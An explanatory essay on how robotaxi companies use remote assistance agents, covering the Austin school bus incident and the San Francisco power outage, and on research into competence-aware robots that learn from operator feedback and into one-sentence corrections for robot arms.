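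The other companies use the same general name for several kinds of contribution. According to its reply, May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices or approve choices the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behavior. Motional's agents can approve a car's plan or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area. At Waymo, the largest of the seven services to give its fleet size, requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars. After each request, they return to a pool and wait for the next one from any car.

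Tesla goes further: according to its reply, operators can take over and drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to a takeover. A specially trained agent can use it to make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

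In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction between remote drivers and advisers. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. His case is good when an assistant's one-word answer determines what the car does next. Both roles count as interventions, but the distinction still matters for timing. A remote driver needs a fast connection at all times, while an adviser can answer several seconds late if the car can wait safely.

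SAE's definition refers to situations that the vehicle cannot manage, but Waymo's cars may also request help as a precaution in ambiguous situations where they could confidently proceed without it. A log of their requests therefore includes some that weren't strictly necessary.

### One request in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary account of the school bus incident covers a single request from beginning to end. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law required traffic to stop.

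The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

By the first question in the classification, this was advice, because the car did all the driving and chose to continue. In practice, the answer determined what the car did. The car was already acting correctly when it asked, and the wrong answer led it to make a mistake.

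All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin case as evidence against that assurance. The assurance is more believable when the advice is a suggested path, because the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The assurance is less believable when a car requests help identifying what its sensors detect, because it does so when its own perception is uncertain and so has much less to check the answer against.

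It could still take into account that agents make mistakes. Suppose the car considers it 70% likely that the bus's signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

A car that always drove on after a "No" would pass an active school bus in about one in nine such cases. Waiting another half minute or asking a second agent is a minor inconvenience by comparison. Given these numbers, a "No" alone should not be enough to let the car go.

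Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a U.S. driver's license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The first seems unlikely, since the agent was in Michigan and the Waymo agents who need only a foreign license work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Remote agents also give cars new goals. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent called emergency services and later directed the car to move to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car stayed there until the police arrived. The directions applied only to that street on that day, so they contained nothing the car could reuse later.

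### Staffing, requests and response times

The companies have published far more about their remote staff than about how often the cars need them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The cars drive over four million miles a week.

This ratio suggests, but does not prove, that the cars rarely need help. If an answer takes an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents could give up to 12,600 answers an hour. The fleet drives an average of about 24,000 miles an hour, so the agents could answer about one request for every two miles of driving. The real rate may be far lower, but the staffing figures are compatible with a wide range of rates, and every company refused to disclose its own.

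Waymo said in its reply to Markey, without giving figures, that the rate of requests per mile has fallen materially over time and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. If the second claim is true, the cars use considerably less advice than the number of requests suggests. The requests they resolve themselves can still interrupt agents, though.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a change it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. Because these figures are shares of all interactions, they don't show whether the cars need help less often. Suppose 900 of 1,000 monthly interactions were originally about obstacles. If those fell to 6 and the other 100 stayed the same, obstacles would account for about 6% of a much smaller total. But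 the share would also be 6% if 60 of 1,000 interactions were about obstacles, and the cars would then need as much help as before, mostly for other reasons.

Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". The companies are more precise about latency, the delay in sending information between car and agent:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 |
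| Waymo | 150 from U.S. centers, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats these differences in latency as a safety concern and cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. They matter less for advice, because a person needs seconds to look at the scene and reply, so another tenth of a second changes little. A long wait for an available agent matters much more, but none of these figures includes it.

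### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for these checks, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion.

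*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) uses figures that Waymo disclosed to show the scale of the stoppages. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, which seems to mistake stoppages for cars.

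In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The remaining 4% is about 64 stoppages, close to the 62 cases in which Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved the car. Waymo counted two more cases in which first responders moved a car, while the city's records contain at least four.

One stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55.

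Waymo has repeatedly acknowledged that requests from its cars piled up. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative gave state regulators this explanation in January. At a city hearing in March, the company also blamed the surge for slow answers on the hotline, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo has little reason to invent a failure of its own planning, so the backlog is well established. Its size is unclear because Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made or how long each one waited.

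A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose agents can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 6 minutes. If requests then fall to 8 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. On a real street, the waiting cars also block other cars, which may then send requests too.

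Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which would have cut cars off from their agents. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also suggests this, and adds that the cars may have rejected the agents' recommendations or that the company may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo told the regulator that, without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be certain that every car needed remote assistance to proceed. The backlog explains some, probably most, of the 1,593 stoppages, but the published records do not show how many.

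Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. His view fits the backlog, since each request was reasonable by itself but the company lacked the capacity to answer them all at once. But the software also determined where the cars waited. According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE Level 3 rather than Level 4. A Level 4 car would have to keep driving safely or reach a safe stop by itself.

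Nothing published so far shows that an update has removed the cars' need to request confirmation. Three days after the outage, Waymo announced that it was "refining" its confirmation protocols, which dated from its early deployment. It was also giving all its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said that the company had released updates to help cars at intersections without working signals, changed its procedures for power outages, and improved staffing for major incidents. Cars that decide more quickly may request confirmation less often, but Waymo has not claimed that they no longer do so.

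Checking the update's effect would require comparing the number of requests per hundred dark signals before and after it, in outages of similar size. Waymo has published neither figure. Even if the next outage goes smoothly, the extra staff could be the reason. State regulators have since asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, and the company supplied its procedures in May, according to Huneycutt (2026).

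### When an update is no longer advice

The San Francisco cars already had a general rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. They requested confirmation because the company had set up checks as a precaution. In terms of the classification, many of the cars may have lacked standing permission to follow the rule without confirmation, rather than knowledge of how to drive.

An operator could have given that permission as retained advice, in a message to every car in the area such as "The power is out here. Treat dark signals as four-way stops, and don't ask for confirmation before midnight." If the cars' software could already interpret such a message, one instruction would have replaced many nearly identical answers.

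The message could also have been dangerous, because police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections that evening. A car that treated those as ordinary four-way stops might have driven against an officer's signal. The message would have needed an exception for intersections with an officer, and the cars would have had to recognize officers reliably. A confirmation request at each intersection takes more work, but it gives a person the chance to notice an officer.

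Waymo says its engineers changed the software of the whole fleet so that cars could use information about outages in a new way. By McCarthy's standard for the Advice Taker, this update is redesign rather than advice. A person can give advice without knowing how the program works, and the program uses it through abilities it already has. Changing when a car sends a request, or what it does with news of a power cut, requires people who know the program and can test the new version.

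Intervention and advice can be parts of the same improvement. Engineers intervene once, by redesigning the cars so that they can use information about power outages. After that, telling the cars that the power has failed in a particular district is advice, which stays useful until the power returns, and each outage requires new advice.

Advice is harder to distinguish from intervention when operators' answers become training data. Motional says that paths its agents review can help train its software and reduce the need for assistance across the fleet. An agent who draws a path around a parked truck is advising one car. If that path later becomes one of thousands of training examples for a new version of the software, the agent has contributed to a redesign, and nobody can easily tell which later decisions depend on that contribution. The agent also can't withdraw it the way an operator withdraws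 a rule.

A fall in interventions means different things depending on whether advice or redesign caused it. If Waymo's cars ask for help less often in the next power cut, it will be mainly because engineers changed and tested the software. The fall would not show that a car can take one agent's answer at one dark signal and handle the next signal alone. The car would have to store the answer and recognize where else it applies to do that.

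## Learning when help is no longer needed

Basich and colleagues designed competence-aware systems, which learn from an operator's approvals, refusals and overrides how much human involvement each action needs. For example, if an operator has approved the same road crossing forty times in a row, a delivery robot has good reason to stop asking for approval there. The system learns from help it needs anyway, so the operator doesn't have to explain the decisions.

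### Levels, permissions and predictions

A competence-aware system combines three models. The domain model is the stochastic shortest path problem, which consists of states, actions, costs and the probabilities T of each outcome when the robot acts by itself.

The autonomy model defines four levels of autonomy. At level 0 a person performs the action, and at level 1 the robot needs approval first. At level 2 the robot acts while a person watches and can take over, and at level 3 it acts alone. The model also contains an autonomy profile, which lists the permitted levels for each combination of state and action. The campus robot operates at level 3 on open ground but is at first limited to levels 0 and 1 at doors and crosswalks. In another simulation, a car has to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. Its initial profile permits levels 0 and 1 before it pulls out, and levels 0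 and 2 in the oncoming lane, where it can't safely stop and wait for approval.

The human feedback model predicts what the operator will do. It contains the probability of each response (λ), the probability of each resulting state if the operator takes over (τ), and the cost to the operator of each kind of help. The system has to estimate λ and τ from experience.

The chance that an action a takes the robot from state s to state s′ depends on the level:

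| Level | Operator's part | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Performs the action | τ(s, a, s′) |
| 1, verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(refusal) × [s′ = s] |
| 2, supervised | Watches and can take over | λ(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| 3, unsupervised | None | T(s, a, s′) |

The term [s′ = s] is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. It accounts for refusals, after which the robot stays where it is. Suppose the robot opens a heavy door on 90% of its attempts, the operator always succeeds, and the operator lets the robot try 80% of the time. The probability that one attempt opens the door is then 1 at level 0, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at level 1, 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92 at level 2, and 0.9 at level 3.

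The planner chooses an action and a level together, such as "open the door, with approval", so the need for help also affects its choice of route. Each state records the level the robot used last. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. An operator who is already watching may be less likely to override the robot, and designers may want to add a small penalty for switching levels too often.

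### A decision at a door

The costs in one of the car simulations in *Competence-Aware Systems* also work for a door. Involving a person costs 10 at level 0, 2 at level 1, 1 at level 2 and nothing at level 3. A refusal costs another 3 and an override another 10. Suppose each attempt at the door also costs 1, and the robot always succeeds if the operator lets it try. After a refusal it hands the door over to the operator, and after an override the operator finishes opening it. If p is the probability that the operator lets the robot proceed, the expected costs are:

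- *Level 0*: 1 + 10 = 11
- *Level 1*: 1 + 2 + (1 − p) × (3 + 11) = 3 + 14(1 − p)
- *Level 2*: 1 + 1 + 10(1 − p) = 2 + 10(1 − p)
- *Level 3*: 1

The robot starts by assuming that the operator is equally likely to accept or refuse. It later learns that the operator accepts 95% of its attempts at green doors and 5% of those at red ones.

| Level | No feedback yet (p = 0.5) | Green door (p = 0.95) | Red door (p = 0.05) |
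|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the robot is permitted to use only levels 0 and 1, it at first asks at every door, since 10 is less than 11. Once it has learned the difference between green and red doors, it still asks at green doors but hands red ones straight to the operator. Asking is worthwhile as long as p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

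A single approval is weak evidence that p, the probability that the operator approves a request, is above 43%. An operator with p at exactly 43% has a 43% chance of approving the first request, but only about a 1.5% chance of approving five in a row.

The planner's model includes no cost for opening a door that the operator wants to keep shut, so level 3 has the lowest cost even at the red door. Only the autonomy profile prevents the robot from opening that door. The robot can therefore follow a restriction even if its model doesn't include the reason for it. Basich and his co-authors regard this as an advantage, since people may know of risks that the robot cannot detect.

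### Permission to try a higher level

At the green door, the robot would do better at level 2 or 3, but it doesn't yet have permission for either. It also has no experience of how the operator behaves at level 2. If it still assumes that the operator would override half its attempts at that level, it estimates the cost of level 2 at 7, compared with 3.7 for asking. It can learn that the real cost is 2.5 only by trying level 2.

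Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error, usually try unfamiliar options at random. This would be dangerous for a robot that might try crossing a road unsupervised. Basich and colleagues therefore proposed gated exploration, in which the system must get permission from a person before it tries a level outside its profile. It works as follows:

1. The system picks a level at random from those it may already use and those next to them, with cheaper levels more likely.
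2. If the profile already permits that level, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the system asks the operator for permission to use it for this action in this state.
4. If the operator agrees, the system adds the level to its profile. If not, the profile stays the same.

The system picks each level with probability proportional to e<sup>−q</sup>, where q is the level's expected cost. At the green door, with costs of 11, 3.7 and 7 for levels 0 to 2, the robot would pick level 2 about 4% of the time. To avoid long waits, the version in *Competence-Aware Systems* increases a level's chances each time the system doesn't pick it.

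An ordinary approval such as "Yes, open it now" applies to one attempt, but permission for level 3 is retained advice that applies every time the robot is in that state. A single answer can therefore remove all later requests at that door. But the system only asks for this permission after comparing expected costs, which it estimates from earlier responses. The operator also has more evidence to judge by after watching the robot open the door many times.

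Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if its profile never includes a level that the operator would not allow. They prove that a level-safe system stays level-safe under gated exploration, because it adds a level only when the operator agrees. The proof doesn't show that the operator was right to agree. For example, an operator may let the robot cross the road alone because they wrongly believe it can judge fast traffic. The system would still be level-safe if the robot then misjudged a gap.

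### What the convergence theorem guarantees

A system is level-optimal if it always acts at its competence, the least costly level given how the operator actually responds. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system approaches level-optimality as the amount of feedback grows without limit, whatever it assumed about the operator at the beginning. The theorem has four main conditions:

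- *Consistent feedback*: The operator gives the same response to identical requests, except for a small rate of error.
- *Stable feedback*: The probabilities of the operator's responses don't change over time and depend only on the current situation. If they change at first, while the operator gets to know the robot, they must eventually settle.
- *Repeated visits*: The system keeps encountering every combination of state and action. A robot that never visits the chemistry building can't learn about its doors.
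- *A path of permitted levels*: The system can get from a level in its initial profile to the best one through neighboring levels, all of which the operator would allow.

The last condition can fail when an operator would let the robot open a door alone but never has time to watch it. The operator refuses level 2, and the robot never asks about level 3 because it moves up one level at a time.

The proof first shows that, with enough responses in every situation, the system's estimates approach the operator's true response rates, and new feedback is eventually no longer expected to change its choice of level. It then shows that gated exploration gives the system some chance of reaching each permitted level, so the system eventually gains access to the best one and uses it.

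The theorem doesn't specify how many responses are enough, but the simulations in *Competence-Aware Systems* give some idea of how much consistency matters. A car drove random routes on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, with three simulated operators who followed their own rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise responded at random. A fourth operator started at 60% and improved with each trip. The car became level-optimal in every state it could reach with all four, but it needed roughly twice as many responses from the 80% operator as from the one who improved, so lasting inconsistency slowed learning more than a poor start did.

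As it learned, the car also changed its routes to avoid the town center and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help. Some of the fall in interventions therefore came from choosing easier roads rather than from needing less help on difficult ones.

### Results on the simulated campus

Basich and colleagues ran two experiments with the delivery robot and repeated each ten times. In the first, the robot made the same delivery on every run, or episode. The table shows the percentage of its actions at each level.

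| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (alone) | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| 2 (supervised) | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (approval) | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (manual) | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

Approval requests fell from 45.8% of actions to none. Supervision rose to half of all actions by episode 25 and then disappeared, so the operator may have to watch more during an early stage of learning. Manual help made up the same share of actions at the end as at the beginning. The robot had stopped asking about actions it could do alone, but it still needed a person for some others. These figures are shares of actions, so they don't show how many times the operator had to help on each delivery.

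By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot chose the right level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach. Across the whole campus, it did so in only about 90% of states, because it had settled on one route and received no more feedback about other places.

In the second experiment, the start and destination changed at random. The robot chose the right level in about 95% of all states by episode 150 and in nearly all of them by episode 450, after about 375 signals. Learning from varied deliveries took longer but prepared the robot much better for new ones, which it could then start with little unnecessary help.

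The researchers point out that every signal came from help that the robot needed anyway, mostly in the early episodes. Even so, at 30 seconds each, 375 responses would take more than three hours of an operator's time. That is a reasonable amount of time for a robot that stays on one campus for years, but much more than giving advice once would take.

The car that had to pass an obstacle needed fewer signals. After fewer than 60 signals, it chose the right level of autonomy in almost 90% of states, even though the researchers limited how far it could generalize. Approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away didn't change its predictions for other distances, but the car could apply what it learned on one single-lane road to others.

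### Finding a feature that the robot has ignored

A level-optimal robot can still need a lot of help. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model doesn't distinguish them. The operator consistently approves attempts on push doors and refuses attempts on pull doors, but the robot can't predict the answer from its model. It will still converge on the best level of autonomy for doors in general, which may be to ask every time or to leave every door to the operator.

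*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes a way to detect this problem. If an operator is consistent, answers that seem random suggest that the operator is using information missing from the robot's model. The method searches for it among features that the robot can already detect but doesn't use in planning:

1. The system looks for a state in which it has at least a set number of responses, 30 in the experiments, but still can't predict any response with enough confidence. The researchers call this an indiscriminate state.
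2. It calculates how strongly each unused feature correlates with the responses in that state.
3. It takes the most promising feature, or set of features, and trains a new model of the operator that includes it.
4. It tests the new model on responses that it held back from training.
5. If the predictions improve by more than a set amount, it adds the feature to its planning model.

In the paper's example, the operator approves half of the robot's requests to open a closed door. Once the robot takes the door's size into account, it finds that the operator approves every request at light doors and refuses every request at heavy ones. With the door costs above, asking at every door has an average cost of 10. If the robot opens light doors by itself and leaves heavy ones to the operator, the average falls to (1 + 11) / 2 = 6. The robot achieves this by making better use of the operator's earlier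 answers, without needing new ones.

To test the method, the researchers gave the campus robot a model that included only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open or closed. The simulated operator also considered the visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they had to be pushed or pulled. The researchers added misleading clues. In one building, for example, the color of a door always matched its size. The operator also gave a random response 5% of the time.

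With random deliveries, the modified robot came close to 100% level-optimality across the campus. The unmodified robot improved by only a few percentage points in each experiment. When the delivery was always the same, the unmodified robot chose the right level in less than 40% of the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points below the modified robot, despite receiving over 100 more signals. It also kept underestimating the cost of its trips because it couldn't predict when the operator would refuse.

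On the fixed delivery, the modified robot could not learn that visibility mattered, because it used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed. More feedback from the same crosswalk would not have helped. The method also can't find a feature that the robot's sensors don't detect. If the operator refuses a crossing because of a parade announced on the radio, the robot has nothing to correlate with the refusal.

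*Competence-Aware Systems* tests a later version with simulated drivers who have different habits. One takes over when the car is waiting behind an obstacle and another vehicle is waiting behind the car, because of social pressure rather than danger. A car whose model ignores the vehicle behind learns to hand over full control in many situations it could have managed. In the obstacle simulation, cars that searched for missing features chose the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all the states they visited, after fewer than 50 signals.

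### Several operators with changing availability

The original model has a single operator, whose response rates eventually settle. A company with many robots usually has several operators, who differ in skill and aren't always free. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adds each operator's condition to the state, along with shared circumstances such as the weather and the current demand for help. The system learns a separate response rate for each of these conditions.

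In one example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice. Half the time the available operator is an expert who can steer it across, and half the time an apprentice who can't. The original model doesn't distinguish between the two, so it estimates that the operator succeeds about half the time and always sends the robot to a less valuable destination. With the extended model, the robot crosses the ice when the expert is on duty and asks for help only on the icy part.

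In a simulation of a drone that takes photographs, the operator could be available, partly available or busy. The extended system reached 100% level-optimality, compared with 78% for the original. In a separate comparison, in which both systems already had accurate estimates of their competence, the extended system reduced the burden on the operator from about 144 to 24. The drone's own score also fell, from 260 to 213, because it took more of the pictures itself and the operator was at least as good at taking them. Subtracting the operator's burden from the score leaves 188 for the extended system and 116 for the original, so the advantage depends on how highly the designers value the operator's time.

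A simulated delivery vehicle with two remote operators gave similar results. The extended system had lower average costs on all eight routes and asked for help about half as often. The same convergence guarantee applies, but Mahmud and colleagues assume that the system can always observe each operator's condition. Software can easily detect whether an operator is helping another vehicle, but detecting fatigue is much harder.

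Robots in a fleet could also share what they learn. If 100 robots learned separately and each needed 375 signals, their operators would have to give 37,500. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) suggests learning from the whole fleet at once, but points out that operators with different standards would violate the assumption of stable feedback. If a lenient operator approved an action that a strict one rejected, their feedback would seem inconsistent. The paper proposes giving operators common criteria, or training them before the system starts collecting their responses.

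### Real operators and what they believe

There is much less evidence from real people. According to Basich, the team tested an initial version on a working autonomous car, and *Competence-Aware Systems* describes this testing as preliminary. The article's experiments all use simulated feedback. Its only data from people are the overrides of two safety drivers, who braked or accelerated while the prototype was driving under supervision.

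Those overrides were hard to predict. None of the 11 features in the car's model had a correlation stronger than 0.40 with any type of override for one driver, or 0.55 for the other. Some features made a particular kind of override more likely with one driver and less likely with the other. Two people are too few to show how drivers in general behave, but their differences show that a model of one driver may not suit another.

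People may also react to something the system has not done yet. The basic model assumes that feedback concerns the current action, so if an operator stops a robot in a corridor because it seems to be heading for a red door, the robot may learn not to drive along corridors. A 2023 doctoral thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to such anticipatory feedback. In related work, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) ran a user study to check their assumptions about how people give stop signals.

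Under the definition that Basich and colleagues use, competence depends on what the operator believes, so a robot can learn its competence perfectly and still rely on help it doesn't need. For example, if a perfectly consistent operator wrongly expects the robot to jam in green doors, the robot will learn to hand control to the operator at each one, at a cost of 11 instead of 1.

Too much confidence in the robot is more dangerous than too little. The method for finding missing features assumes that the operator will stop the robot from doing things it can't do, and that the robot's own model is accurate wherever it is allowed to act alone. The system learns to predict the operator's responses, but it doesn't revise its estimate of its own skill when it fails. If the operator wrongly approves of the robot opening heavy doors, it will learn to try them without asking, and its planner will keep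 predicting success even after failures. One suggested remedy is a training period in which operators watch the robot at work before their responses count.

A robot that has learned to act alone also receives less feedback. In the original model, level 3 produces no responses, so the robot would not detect that the operator had changed their mind about a door or that someone had fitted it with a stronger spring. Gated exploration only adds levels to the profile. For changes to the robot itself, Basich suggests returning every affected action to a lower level, so that the robot has to regain its permissions. The operator would then have to answer some questions again.

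## Single corrections that robots reuse

Basich and colleagues' delivery robot needed about 375 responses from its operator before it chose the right level of autonomy almost everywhere. A sentence that explains what went wrong contains more information than a yes or a no, so a robot might need far fewer responses of that kind. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, by Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), a person watches a video of a robot arm failing at a task and writes one sentence about the mistake. The robot then reuses the correction whenever it attempts that task.

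### How a sentence becomes a movement

The arms run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl in the top drawer", into movements. These models often fail after a small change, such as a different table height. Retraining them requires new demonstrations each time, so Kwon and colleagues leave the model as it is. At each step t, the model produces an action a<sub>t</sub> made up of seven numbers. Three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The correction adds an offset δ<sub>t</sub>:

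corrected action = a<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub>.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts the sentence into an offset by identifying which of the seven numbers to change, in which direction, by how much and during which seconds. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push that starts after one second and ends after two. "Slightly" means 30–50% of the largest step that the arm's controller allows, "more" means 50–80%, and "much" means 80–100%. The push builds from zero and fades back to zero within its time window.

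In the drawer task, the uncorrected arm got stuck at the top drawer until its time ran out after 13.3 seconds. The correction pushed the arm down during the first half second, and the model then completed the task by itself. The correction only has to bring the arm to a position from which the model can succeed.

During that half second, the person and the model share control, in Ong and colleagues' sense. The sentence is also retained advice, because the robot reuses it without asking again.

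### Why only errors of size are within reach

To find out which failures an offset could fix, Kwon and colleagues ran two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π<sub>0.5</sub>, on 90 simulated tasks outside their training. One annotator sorted the 133 failing combinations of model and instruction into four types.

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row | 47% | 50% |
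| Perception failure | Takes a can when the instruction asks for milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches for the right object but not far enough | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

An offset can reliably fix only execution misalignment, where the model has the right target and plan but gets the size of a movement wrong. An offset to the left might bring the gripper to the correct bowl once, but it would fail as soon as somebody rearranged the bowls. More than 70% of the failing instructions have other causes, so offsets cannot reliably fix them. An operator could still correct the choice of bowl by saying "take the other bowl" to a robot that can interpret the sentence.

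The mistake also has to recur at about the same time and by about the same amount, because the stored push never changes. The correction recovered 9 of 10 failures in the black bowl task, where the arm failed in much the same way every time. It did worst on closing the top drawer, where each failure was different.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In simulation, the researchers repeated only the failed attempts, this time with the correction. On 40 tasks from the model's training, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures, raising the success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328 failures, raising the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. Most of those 328 failures were of types that an offset cannot fix. Only 64 came from the 13 instructions with execution misalignment, and the researchers wrote corrections for just four of those instructions.

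Some failures might have become successes on a second try even without a correction, because the model's actions vary randomly between attempts. Kwon and colleagues did not compare corrected attempts with plain retries.

The test on a real arm is more convincing because the robot used the correction on every attempt. Before the test, the arm succeeded on 95% of its attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The researchers then moved its base. In each of two conditions with the same object, the arm succeeded on 10 of 30 attempts without a correction and on all 30 with one. With a new object, the correction raised its successes from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. When the task was folding a shirt or stacking boxes, the arm succeeded on 0 of 30 attempts both with and without a correction, because it never got past the first step.

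Each set of 30 attempts consisted of three runs of ten, and the researchers wrote a separate correction for each failing run. In both same-object conditions, one run already succeeded 9 or 10 times out of 10, while the other two failed almost every time. Reaching 30 out of 30 therefore took at least two corrective sentences per condition. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. In the one setup it was written for, it made further help unnecessary for all ten attempts, eight to ten of which would otherwise have needed a person's help.

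### Recovered failures minus broken successes

A correction that the robot applies every time can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues define the net gain as

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β,

where p is the failure rate without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that it recovers, and β is the share of successes that it breaks.

One simulated task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The correction pushed the arm slightly forward and down between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. Without it, the arm failed on 9 of 50 attempts and succeeded on 41. When the researchers applied the correction to all 50, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes:

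Δ = (9/50 × 5/9) − (41/50 × 8/41) = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06.

With the correction, the arm succeeded on 38 attempts instead of 41. If the researchers had retried only the failures, as they did for their main simulation results, the correction would have appeared to raise the total from 41 to 46.

Both figures can be right because they describe different robots. The higher one applies to a robot that can detect that it has failed and then start again. Starting again takes no effort in simulation, but a real arm that drops the mug may need a person to notice and put it back, which is an intervention. If the mug breaks, the arm has reached a dead end.

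The net gain also depends on how often the robot fails without the correction. If the arm had failed at the microwave 90% of the time, with the same ρ and β, the gain would have been 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. This helps explain why the corrections worked so well on the real arm, which had few successes left to lose after the move. It also means a good correction can become harmful. If engineers retrained the model so that it rarely missed, the stored push would keep moving an arm that was already in the right place.

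### Who gives the corrections

The researchers wrote all these corrections themselves, so the results don't show how well other people would do. When GPT-5 mini wrote corrections from the same videos, it recovered no failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people contribute a sense of how large a mistake was and when it happened. A test of one small model with a simple prompt is weak evidence for that, but they also cite early tests in which a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a robot directly. It sometimes misjudged lift heights and approach angles, even on tasks it seemed to understand.

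Ordinary supervisors also make mistakes about when to correct a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put colored shapes into matching holes and to push it by hand whenever it needed correcting. Each person supervised 64 attempts. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths.

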